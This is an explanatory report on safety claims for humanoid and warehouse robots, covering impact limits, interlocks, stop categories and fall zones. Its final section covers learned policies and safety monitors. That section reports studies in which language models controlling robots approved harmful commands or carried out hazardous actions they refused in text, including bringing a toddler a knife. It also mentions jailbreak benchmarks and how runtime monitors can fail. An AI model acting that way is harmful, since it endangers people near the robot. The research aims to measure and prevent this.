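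Eyes and throats have no usable limit. DGUV prohibits any contact with them and wants designers to keep the robot's working range away from the head. This is feasible with an adult seated at a workbench, but much harder around children, whose faces are at about the height of an adult's waist. The Mainz volunteers were all adults, and DGUV warns that their results do not readily transfer to sick people. ISO 10218-2 does not cover home robots, so a maker who cites these limits for one is applying them outside the standard's scope.

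Gravity can also supply energy that the motors do not. According to the formula, the chest absorbs 1.6 joules at the 280 N limit. A 5 kg box that falls one metre lands with 49 joules, about 30 times as much, even if the robot that dropped it was barely moving. A humanoid that falls over poses the same problem with more mass. A gentle push can also injure someone by knocking them to the floor. DGUV requires that the robot not knock the operator over, but the formula has no term for balance.

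Zanella and colleagues point out that when a person and a robot carry something together for hours, strain builds up in the person's muscles and joints without any collision, and existing standards do not address this strain.

### NEO and the head injury criterion

NEO, a home humanoid from 1X Technologies, weighs about 30 kg. In *Our Approach to General-Purpose Androids*, 1X argues that highly geared joints make ordinary robots rigid and unsafe, and calls its own design "intrinsically compliant, safe". NEO's motors pull on tendons through very little gearing. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives ratios of roughly 5:1 to 15:1 for the hand, compared with 100:1 or 200:1 in many other robots.

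A motor's inertia, felt from the output side of its gears, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so the same motor feels 100 times heavier through 100:1 gears than through 10:1. Someone who bumps into a finger with a low gear ratio can push the motor backwards, and 1X has filmed its robot hand yielding in a closing drawer. 1X gives the fingertip force as up to 45 N, well under ISO's 140 N limit for a trapped hand. These physical properties are good but limited evidence of safety.

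Low gearing reduces force but increases speed. iFixit, a repair-guide site, lists a top hand speed of 8 m/s for NEO. If the hand struck with an effective mass of 1 kg (an assumed figure), ISO's formula would allow 1.8 m/s against a chest and 0.26 m/s against a face. Something other than the gearing would therefore have to keep the hand slow near people. If software does this, it is performing a safety function, and a buyer should ask for its safety rating.

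iFixit also lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. The measure comes from research on car crashes and scores how violently a blow accelerates the head:

HIC = T × a^2.5

Here a is the average acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), over a period of T seconds, and the tester picks the period that gives the highest score. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger note in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that early robotics papers used metres per second squared instead of g. Because of the exponent, that mistake inflates a score by a factor of about 300.

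A score of 250 is low for a car crash, but it still allows a hard blow. Accelerating a head at 49 g for 15 milliseconds would produce this score and take the head from rest to 7 m/s. For the 4.4 kg head mass that ISO uses, the force would be about 2,100 N, or 16 times the limit for the skull. The criterion also misses other injuries, such as those from slow crushing. A head trapped against a wall hardly accelerates, so a robot could crush it slowly and score close to zero.

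NEO's true figure may be far below 250. iFixit's list omits who measured the 250 figure, how fast the blow was, and which part of the robot struck. Without those details, nobody outside 1X can repeat the test.

The restrictions on hot, heavy and sharp objects that Hill Dickinson reported are less plausible as physical limits. 1X says the hands can, for example, pour tea from a kettle and use a screwdriver, and iFixit lists a lifting capacity of 70 kg. The hardware can evidently handle at least some of these objects, so any restriction has to come from software or from the instructions to the owner.

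### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in a federal court in northern California on 21 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. According to *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a detailed account of the complaint, he alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 humanoid produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee, and that Figure removed one physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

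A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Figure had not filed a response when that coverage appeared, and there seem to be no reports of a ruling since, so the allegations remain unproven.

If Gruendel's baseline was ISO's limit for the skull, 20 times that would be 2,600 N, not far above the 2,100 N in the example of a blow with an HIC of 250. "HIC below 250" and "20 times the pain threshold" could therefore describe blows of similar force, although the first sounds much safer. A buyer comparing two humanoids needs results from the same test on both, with the force in newtons.

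### The cost of weakness

An arm that physically could not push harder than 140 N could hold up at most 14 kg, and part of that would be its own weight. Lower gearing does not get around this, because the motor loses force as it gains speed. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for force-limited robots, which rules out much of what a warehouse stores.

The loss of speed can be just as serious. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot could meet any of these limits by staying switched off. They worked out limits for a Franka Panda, a light arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. Without reliable information about which part of a person the robot might hit, or whether it might trap them, the limit has to be set for a trapped face, at about 0.1 m/s. With reliable information that it could only bump an arm or torso in open space, the robot could move more than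 ten times faster. The safety claim would then depend on the cameras and software that supply the information, rather than on the arm being harmless.

The warehouse robot would have to move at only 0.18 m/s to protect people's shins, while a worker carrying the same box walks nearly eight times as fast. The robot's maker will almost certainly let it exceed 0.18 m/s and rely on the scanner to stop it in time.

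## Interlocks, emergency stops and robots that fall without power

The scanner protects people only if the stop works regardless of what the learned policy is doing and starts while the person is still far enough away. Engineers have well-tested ways to achieve both, but most of these methods depend on the robot staying upright when its motors lose power.

### How a hardwired stop works

Suppose a fence with a gate surrounds part of the warehouse, and the robot works at full speed inside it. Opening the gate separates two contacts in a switch, and each breaks its own low-voltage circuit to a safety relay. If either circuit loses current, the relay's output contacts open and cut the enabling signal to the motor drives, the electronics that power the motors.

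A drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second to produce a rotating magnetic field. A function called safe torque off removes the signal that enables this switching, so the motor produces no torque even if the policy keeps commanding full speed. The stop takes no input from the policy, so it works equally well if the policy is faulty or hacked.

A cut cable or a dead power supply also removes the enabling signal, so most faults in the circuit stop the robot. If the first contact sticks, the second can still stop it. After a stop, someone has to press a reset button, which the installer should put outside the fence, where the person pressing it has a clear view of the space inside.

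Where there is no fence, a laser scanner can replace the gate switch. It sweeps an infrared beam across an arc, times the reflections, and switches off its outputs if anything is inside a zone that the installer has drawn. Scanners and modern safety controllers contain software, so "hardwired" is often an imprecise term for them. The signal may also travel over a data network. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a protocol that carries emergency-stop signals and sensor feedback inside an earlier Digit. Safety protocols check every message, and the receiver triggers a stop if one is missing or garbled. An assessor can still rate the safety software because it is small, rarely changes and runs separately from the policy.

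An emergency-stop button usually acts through the same relay or controller, but it works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button. If that takes 1.5 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 m before it starts to brake. The button is therefore a poor substitute for a scanner, though it is a useful backup.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Removing torque does not by itself bring anything to rest. A rolling base coasts, and a raised arm drops unless a brake holds it. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, distinguishes three ways to stop. (They have nothing to do with the circuit categories in ISO 13849-1, which unfortunately use some of the same numbers.)

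| Stop category | What happens | Effect on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The brakes clamp, and the sudden halt may throw the box |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine, then lose power | The robot stops smoothly, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine and stay powered | The robot stands still under active control |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the motors end up without power. Category 1 suits the warehouse robot better, because the motors can slow the robot without dropping its load. The safety controller can cut the torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the robot has slowed down, so that a faulty drive can do damage for only a fraction of a second.

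### How far away the stop has to start

ISO 13855 is the general standard for how far from a hazard to place a safeguard. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, consider it the most relevant reference for separating people from humanoids. They point out that with a mobile robot both the person and the hazard are moving, so the designer has to calculate their movements together. The usual formula for the minimum separation is:

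S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the safety system takes to react, t_s the time the robot then takes to stop, and d_s the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far someone can reach before the scanner detects them, and Z for errors in the measured positions.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s straight towards the robot, which is driving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, and the robot then brakes at a constant rate, stopping in another 0.3 s.

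- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before braking and ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking.

The total is 0.89 m before the allowances C and Z, which can add more than the rest of the sum. If C is 0.85 m, roughly an arm's length, and Z is 0.1 m, the separation grows to 1.84 m.

Speed has a large effect too. At 2 m/s with the same braking force, the robot needs 0.6 s to stop and the basic distance rises from 0.89 to 1.92 m. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the basic distance is 1.52 m at 1 m/s. A scanner zone drawn for a dry floor may therefore be too small on a rainy day, when people walk in with wet boots.

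The formula also assumes that the scanner can detect the person at distance S. If someone steps out from behind a rack 0.2 m in front of the robot, the robot will hit them even if they stand still, because it needs 0.25 m to stop. Even when the robot stops in time, the person may walk into it. The calculation supports the claim that the robot will be at rest before an adult can touch it, provided that the adult approaches in the scanner's view at no more than 1.6 m/s.

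### The table-saw brake

The user of a table saw has to work with their hands near the blade, so distance cannot protect them. SawStop, an American manufacturer, sells saws that put a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so the signal changes when skin touches the blade. The saw then fires a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade within a few milliseconds.

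The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2017, and again in 2023, to require that all table saws limit the depth of cut to 3.5 mm when a test probe standing in for a finger meets the spinning blade at 1 m/s. A hand at that speed travels 3.5 mm in 3.5 milliseconds, so the saw has about that long to stop the blade or pull it out of the way.

This is a good hardware claim because it gives the depth of the injury and the speed of the approaching hand, and any laboratory with a probe and a saw can check it. It does not include a promise that the saw "cannot cut off a finger", although the figures roughly mean that for a hand moving at 1 m/s or less. A hand moving three times as fast would probably get a much deeper cut. The brake also does nothing about kickback, in which the blade throws the wood at the user.

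The commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Other manufacturers had objected that SawStop's patents would give it a monopoly, but that objection was about competition and is not evidence against the engineering claim.

Users of a SawStop saw can switch off its brake to cut wet wood or metal, which would otherwise trigger it. A claim about the saw's safety therefore has to specify whether the brake is on.

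### Where interlocks fail

People defeat interlocks mainly because interlocks slow them down. A worker who clears jams 20 times a shift may tape a spare magnet or key to the gate switch so the robot keeps running with the gate open. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that people defeat about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. Coded switches, which respond only to their own key, are harder to defeat. Designing the machine so that it rarely jams is probably more effective, because it removes the reason to defeat the interlock.

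A robot's safety sensors can have blind spots even when nobody has acted improperly. A typical laser scanner on a mobile robot scans a single flat plane a little above the floor, where it detects shins well. It can miss a person leaning out from a ladder, or the robot's own arms if they stick out past the base. An arm that reaches 0.5 m beyond the base uses up more than half of the 0.9 m separation. Installers can add sensors, but then they have to show that these are as reliable as the scanner.

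A scanner's zone can also be the wrong size. Suppose a software update raises the robot's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s and nobody redraws the zone. Every component works as certified, but the robot can still hit someone because it now needs more than twice the distance to stop. This is a systematic fault, so the PFH calculation would not show it. A safety function that caps the speed would prevent it, as long as the update could not change the cap.

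Maintenance puts people in the places that interlocks are supposed to keep empty. A technician can be behind the robot when a colleague shuts the gate and presses reset. Safe torque off also doesn't protect against electric shock, because it leaves the drive's wiring live. Each technician therefore usually locks the main power switch off with a personal padlock. This works well for cleaning and repairs, but not for testing a movement, which needs the power on.

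An interlock may share software with the machine it is supposed to stop, for instance when one computer both runs the policy and processes the scanner's readings. Buyers should ask to see the stop signal's whole path, since a physical red button may just send a request to the main computer.

### Why cutting power can make a robot dangerous

The warehouse robot stands on wheels and stays up when its motors lose power, but a two-legged robot usually falls. Agility Robotics ran into this problem while developing Digit. Its third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. The company then added an external safety controller, but when communication with it failed, the robot fell over. Stopping when a signal is lost is sound practice for an ordinary machine, but it created a new hazard for Digit. Agility later moved the safety controller onto the robot and added a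 category 1 stop, so that Digit could halt under control before its power went off.

Prather and Keller explain that a legged robot must be assumed to be unstable even when every joint is braked and unpowered, which is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm. In their report from a study group of the IEEE, an engineering association, they find that existing robot standards are mostly written for robots with a fixed or statically stable base. The one exception they identify, the American standard R15.08-1, does not exclude balancing robots, but it covers tipping only when the cause is a load that is too heavy or too far out. ISO's standard for service robots refers to stability tests for wheelchairs.

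A humanoid robot releases considerable energy when it falls. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) gives the new Digit 5 a height of 1.81 m and a weight of 129 kg, nearly twice the 66 kg average that Prather and Keller report for humanoids. If we assume its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, it releases about 1,100 joules when it topples over, compared with 49 joules for the falling 5 kg box.

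### Ratings, tests and fall zones for humanoids

No controller can keep a legged robot upright against every push, so the IEEE group accepts that makers can reduce the risk of falls but not eliminate it. A claim that a humanoid "cannot fall on anyone" would therefore have to rest on something other than the robot's balance, such as a fence or an overhead gantry.

The group also doubts that a PL or SIL is enough to rate balance. A rate of failures per hour suits a relay, which either opens or does not. Whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on its posture, its load, the floor and how hard someone bumped into it, and it may fall even when every component works. The group would instead rate balance by how often the robot recovers under stated conditions. It suggests as a model ISO 21448, a standard for cars that covers hazards arising without any malfunction.

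Prather and Keller's report suggests six kinds of test. In one, testers push and pull a standing robot on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces, and record the largest disturbance it survives and how long it takes to recover. The other five cover walking, carrying loads, handling objects, physical contact with people, and deliberately making the robot fall. A regulator could then set a pass mark for each use, requiring more stability in public places than in a factory with trained staff.

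Good results would be evidence about the tested tasks, but humanoids do many things at once, in far more combinations than anyone could test. The IEEE group acknowledges that nobody has proved that robots that pass such tests will do equally well at work. It therefore also wants robots to measure their own stability as they move. One existing criterion is that the robot can still regain its balance with a single step onto a spot within reach. A controller could block any movement that would violate this criterion. The group calls the criterion necessary but not sufficient, because it does not measure how stable a robot is.

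To keep people away, the report describes a zone around the robot that covers everywhere it might land. The zone's radius equals the robot's height, and it extends further in the direction the robot is moving. The report offers this as an illustration, not a recommended standard. For Digit 5, the radius would be 1.81 m when the robot is standing still, about twice the basic separation for the warehouse robot.

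A maker also cannot rely on the contact limits for force-limited arms. Those limits are based on the assumption that stopping the joints ends the danger, and the IEEE group considers the equivalent limits for humanoids completely unknown.

### The disagreement over powering down

Proposals differ on whether a robot that has stopped near a person should keep power to its motors. Barez proposes a physical emergency brake, following the usual rule for machines that a dangerous robot should lose the ability to move. In the IEEE group's example, when a person comes close, the robot plants both feet and stands almost still under power, in a posture from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed. This is closer to a category 2 stop. An Agility representative interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* takes a position in between, saying that a humanoid should recognise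 a person and power off parts of itself.

Cutting power is the only kind of stop that doesn't depend on the robot's software. If a humanoid is thrashing because its controller has failed, keeping that controller in charge of the motors is the worst possible response, and a fall may do less harm. But a safety system stops a robot far more often for ordinary reasons, such as someone walking past. If ten people a day came near a humanoid and each triggered a category 0 stop, it could fall ten times a day, sometimes on the person it was supposed to protect.

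Both arguments seem right, but for different situations. A humanoid needs a powered stop for when its controller is working properly and a power cut for when it is not, plus a simple, reliable device to detect which is the case. Nobody has yet shown publicly how to rate such a device.

A controlled descent avoids part of the dilemma, because a seated robot can lose power without falling far. But sitting down requires balance, so the software that balances the robot becomes part of the safety function. If a neural network does the balancing, as in Figure's robot, the stop depends again on the kind of component that a hardwired circuit was meant to bypass. The descent can also create new hazards, for instance when an arm swings out as a counterweight. The IEEE group notes that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, and asks for guidance on which of these movements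 should be acceptable.

### ISO's draft standard

The committee draft of ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The robot can have legs or wheels, and any number of arms. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and covers intended use and misuse the maker could reasonably foresee.

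It excludes homes, hospitals and other non-industrial settings, so it would not cover a household humanoid such as NEO. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, which could matter for humanoids that people steer remotely. Robots that people ride or wear are outside its scope, as are hazards from very cold rooms, explosive air, or dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into applications. Until that part exists, a maker could meet part 1 without establishing whether a particular installation is safe.

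In June 2026 the draft of ISO 25785-1 was at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had begun consulting the committee on it. It still faced a wider vote and possibly a final one. No maker can therefore claim certification to the finished standard, though it may say that it follows the draft. Agility Robotics is helping to write the standard and a related American technical report, R15.108. Manufacturers often take part in such work, and few others have comparable experience here, but the company has a stake in the outcome.

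### Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. The company wants it to be "cooperatively safe", meaning it can share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Agility's Melonee Wise distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at once, and said no humanoid was yet cooperatively safe. Agility's representative told McKinsey that the company had solved the problem and would introduce a robot with this ability. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development objective.

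Digit 5 is designed to steer clear, stop or sit down when its sensors detect a person, depending on the situation. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. This is sensible because it lowers the robot's centre of mass before anyone is within reach. One staged encounter cannot show how reliably the robot detects people or whether it always gets down in time.

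A robot may not have time to sit down before a person enters its fall zone. Suppose Digit 5 is standing still, reacts in 0.1 s and takes 2 s to sit (both times are assumed). A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.4 m in that time. To be seated before the person enters the 1.81 m fall zone, the robot would have to detect them about 5.2 m away. At many warehouse corners, people come into view much closer than that. The robot might have to stop there and stay standing, or approach slowly, already crouching.

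Agility has outlined the safety system. NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer runs the human detection, and an independent safety controller on the robot can step in without a cloud connection. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls the control mechanism "software-based". This is compatible with Agility's description, because safety controllers normally run software, but neither description establishes how much the two systems share. If the detection network misses someone, even a fully independent controller would not be triggered. And if the main computer crashes while Digit 5 is walking, something else has to keep the robot balanced long enough to sit, but Agility's public descriptions do not specify what.

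The company has also brought in FORT Robotics, which makes safety equipment for machines. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT's contribution includes a pendant that lets a person halt a robot, and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. A camera on the far side of a blind corner could provide the missing metres of warning. The safety claim would then cover the building as well as the robot, so a customer might invalidate it by moving a rack or a camera.

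As far as public information shows, only earlier models have independent approval. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit was approved on one customer's production line by a nationally recognized testing laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA authorises to check products. The company adds that large fulfilment centres require audits by such laboratories. The approval is an outside check, but it covers a robot working behind barriers, which is also where Agility's operating hours come from. The list of standards that Digit was "built to comply with" is the company's own claim. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports performance level d for the earlier robot's safety controller. The new model needs a new assessment because it has a new detection system and a much heavier body.

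NVIDIA says that Agility is joining its inspection laboratory to speed up development of Digit 5. Joining is a step towards an assessment, but no certificate for the robot's human detection, its sitting manoeuvre or its use without barriers appears to be public. Agility expects to give early customers access in the first half of 2027 and to sell the robot generally by the end of that year. Claims Journal's headline says the humanoid "can work safely alongside people", while the article says it is "designed to". A buyer should treat safe work alongside people as a design goal until an outside assessor has tested it.

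## Learned policies and the safety monitors around them

A scanner can stop the warehouse robot when someone steps in front of it, but it doesn't affect which box the robot picks up or where it puts the box down. The learned policy makes those choices. Training can make a policy much less likely to do harm. A maker can also add a safety monitor, a separate component that checks the policy's commands while the robot runs and overrides the unsafe ones. Training and safety monitors each prevent some harms that the other misses.

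### From images and words to movements

Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Suppose a worker tells the warehouse robot to put the small box on the top shelf. The software splits each camera image into small patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, then turns each piece into a list of numbers for the network to combine. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the web, so the VLA can often link "small box" to the right patches even if that box never appeared in any robot's training.

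The last stage produces the motion. Google's RT-2, an early VLA from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and picked one, much as a chatbot picks its next word. One such movement was how far the gripper goes left or right. Many later models start from random numbers and refine them into a short sequence of positions for all the joints. The robot carries out the movement, takes new pictures and repeats the cycle until the task is done.

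Longer tasks often involve a second model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system, in which a reasoning model observes the room, plans the steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks progress. Some researchers skip the VLA. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, controlled robot arms without any training for that robot, though slowly.

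### Why training leaves some risk

Developers train VLAs largely on demonstrations, in which people steer a robot through tasks by remote control. Each recorded moment i consists of the images and instruction, x_i, and the movement the person made, a_i. For a model like RT-2, training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/N) × Σ log p(a_i | x_i)

N is the number of recorded moments, and p(a_i | x_i) is the probability the network assigns to the movement the person made. The total gets smaller as the network copies people better.

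Training optimises an average, so rare events barely affect the result. If a hand lies under the box in one moment out of 100,000, the network can get that moment badly wrong and still score almost as well. Developers can add examples of hazards, but only of hazards they have thought of. A scene unlike anything in the data does not enter the average. Google DeepMind (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks outside the training data as a known limitation of its VLA for running directly on robots.

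Training lowers the probability of harmful movements but does not reduce it to zero, because a network like RT-2 gives each of its 256 possible steps some probability. A maker can remove chance by having the robot always choose the most likely step, but a shadow or an unfamiliar jacket may still change which step that is. Some developers also penalise harm while a robot learns by trial and error, but the penalty can only act on harms that occur during the trials.

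Even a small error rate produces many mistakes in a robot that moves all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that a robot making 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99% of the time. At 99.9999%, it would make one mistake every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots would still make ten a day, though most of these would hurt nobody.

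### Tests of harmful behaviour

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London tested whether language models would approve harmful requests to a robot (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*). They used everyday scenes, such as helping someone in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home, and based the harmful requests partly on FBI reports about people who stalk others with tracking tags and spy cameras. Some requests stated the harm openly and others only implied it.

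*Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (The Robot Report, 2025) reports that every model tested failed. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutches or cane. Several judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers or to photograph someone in the shower without consent. When the prompts included personal details, one model proposed that the robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

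The first version of this paper dates from June 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models, which are much better at refusing such requests in text. That improvement carries over only partly to robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five hazardous requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank into a pot of water. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18–25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the command format. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the gripper's position. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, did not refuse in any of its physical trials.

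A lack of information cannot be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects on the table. The models refused the power-bank request in 68 of 70 samples when asked in text for a robot's plan, but never refused it when they had the same list and control of the arm.

The transcripts from the physical robot suggest several causes. The model often misidentified the object. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, never recognised a baby doll as a doll. In other trials the model named the object but did not work out what would happen to it. In the 174 runs that went ahead with the burner, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these dangers in text. Only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through a task, which suggests that the models rarely reconsidered once the arm was moving.

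These figures are refusal rates for five requests with one wording each, not injury rates. Alt's earlier experiments also showed a version of this gap between words and actions. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how five Claude models behaved in text and when controlling a simulated robot in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were meant to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of the rate in real homes. Even so, a maker cannot show that its robot is safe by citing the model's good behaviour in chat.

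### The ASIMOV benchmarks and written rules

Google DeepMind named its series of robot-safety tests after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey a law against injuring people. When asked in 2009 why they did not build Asimov's laws into their robots, roboticists replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have partly removed this obstacle, because developers can now put rules in English into the model's instructions.

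A set of such rules is often called a constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) had models write constitutions and then amend them automatically, and tested the results on the first ASIMOV benchmark. With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched the desired answer in 84.3% of cases. This was a real improvement over having no rules, but nearly one answer in six was still wrong.

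The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether a model can judge the risk of injury, obey a particular robot's physical limits, and notice danger developing in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, no major model had a violation rate below 30% when it had to combine a robot's physical limits with what it saw. The models included the 2025 releases GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, also found that models did worse with images and video than with text, and that small models and those with less time to compute usually did worse. These weaknesses are a problem for robots, which depend on cameras and have to respond quickly.

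Jindal and colleagues write that closing these gaps will enable AI to meet standards such as IEC 61508. Even a model that made one decision an hour and violated a limit once in 1,000 decisions would fail 1,000 times as often as performance level d allows.

Google DeepMind has since reported progress. In July 2026 it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's newest reasoning model at the time beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model also halted a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

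Hostile instructions can defeat trained refusals, and ASIMOV-Jailbreak, the newest benchmark in the series, measures how often they do. Google DeepMind released it on 10 November 2026 and reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). This score applies only to the attacks in the test.

Written rules can also make a robot less useful. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) reports that adding Asimov's first law to the instructions of models that controlled a robot's force reduced harm, but also made the models less able to do helpful things that require firm contact.

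### An untrusted policy with a simple backup

Long before robots ran on neural networks, engineers had controllers too complicated to verify. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture, which is designed to keep a machine safe whatever its complicated controller does. It adds a backup controller that does much less, perhaps only braking, but is simple enough to verify. A monitor keeps checking whether the backup could still keep the machine safe, and switches to the backup before that stops being true.

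Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1 m/s towards someone who is standing still, and its maker wants a gap of at least 0.5 m. By the earlier stopping figures, the robot covers 0.10 m while the system reacts and 0.15 m while it brakes, so the monitor has to switch to braking by the time the gap shrinks to 0.75 m. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 m between checks, so the threshold has to be 0.85 m. The monitor allows any command from the policy until the gap reaches that threshold.

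ASTM International, a standards body, adopted the same idea for aircraft in its standard F3269. The aircraft maker surrounds a complex function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and concentrates the assurance work on those parts. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, a well-known example, leaves the pilot in control until almost the last moment when the aircraft could still avoid the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

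A robot maker can use the same method, but compliance with an aircraft standard would not show that a robot meets ISO 10218. The backup may also be harder to design, because a robot between two racks may have nowhere to go, whereas an F-16 nearly always has empty sky above it.

### The control-barrier condition

Switching to the backup tends to stop the robot abruptly. A control barrier function can instead trim the policy's commands, and it trims them more as the danger gets closer. The designer chooses a quantity, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If d is the gap to the person in metres and the minimum is 0.5 m, then:

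h = d − 0.5

The control-barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The gain, γ, determines how late the robot may leave its slowing down. If the robot approaches at speed v_r and the person at v_p, the gap shrinks at v_r + v_p, so the condition becomes:

v_r + v_p ≤ γ(d − 0.5)

With a gap of 1.2 m and a gain of 1 per second, the right-hand side is 0.7 m/s, so the robot may approach a standing person at up to that speed. The monitor reduces a policy command of 1 m/s to 0.7 m/s and leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged. The limit falls to 0.3 m/s at a gap of 0.8 m and to zero at 0.5 m.

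The guarantee holds because a quantity that shrinks at a rate of at most γ times its own size stays at or above h₀e^(−γt), where h₀ is its starting value, and this expression approaches zero without reaching it. A robot that starts 1.2 m from a standing person is still at least 0.76 m away after one second and 0.53 m after three.

Now suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. At a gap of 1.2 m the condition becomes v_r ≤ 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.9, so the robot must back away at 0.9 m/s or faster. If a rack is behind it, or it cannot reverse that fast, no command meets the condition and the guarantee no longer holds.

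It can also lapse in an open aisle, because a real robot needs time to change speed. Suppose the robot was approaching at 0.7 m/s when the person set off, and can change its speed by 3.3 m/s per second, the braking rate in the earlier example. It needs almost half a second to reach 0.9 m/s in reverse, and by then the gap is 0.48 m, which is below the minimum.

The maker could defend the narrower claim that the robot never drives towards a person less than 0.5 m away. That claim can be true even when a rack is directly behind the robot.

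### What the monitor relies on

A control-barrier condition is a mathematical statement about a model of the robot and its surroundings. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 methods of checking robot behaviour and concluded that rule-based and formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only where their criteria, estimates of the robot's state and assumptions about its dynamics are accurate. For the warehouse robot, each of these can be inaccurate for ordinary reasons.

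The monitor sets its speed limit from the measured distance to the nearest person, so errors in that measurement matter. If the cameras place someone 0.3 m farther away than they really are, then at a true gap of 1.2 m the monitor allows 1.0 m/s instead of 0.7 m/s, and the robot can get as close as 0.2 m to the person. If the cameras miss the person altogether, the monitor applies no limit. When a neural network detects people, the guarantee is only as reliable as that network. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when they detect someone in the robot's operating area, and adds that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

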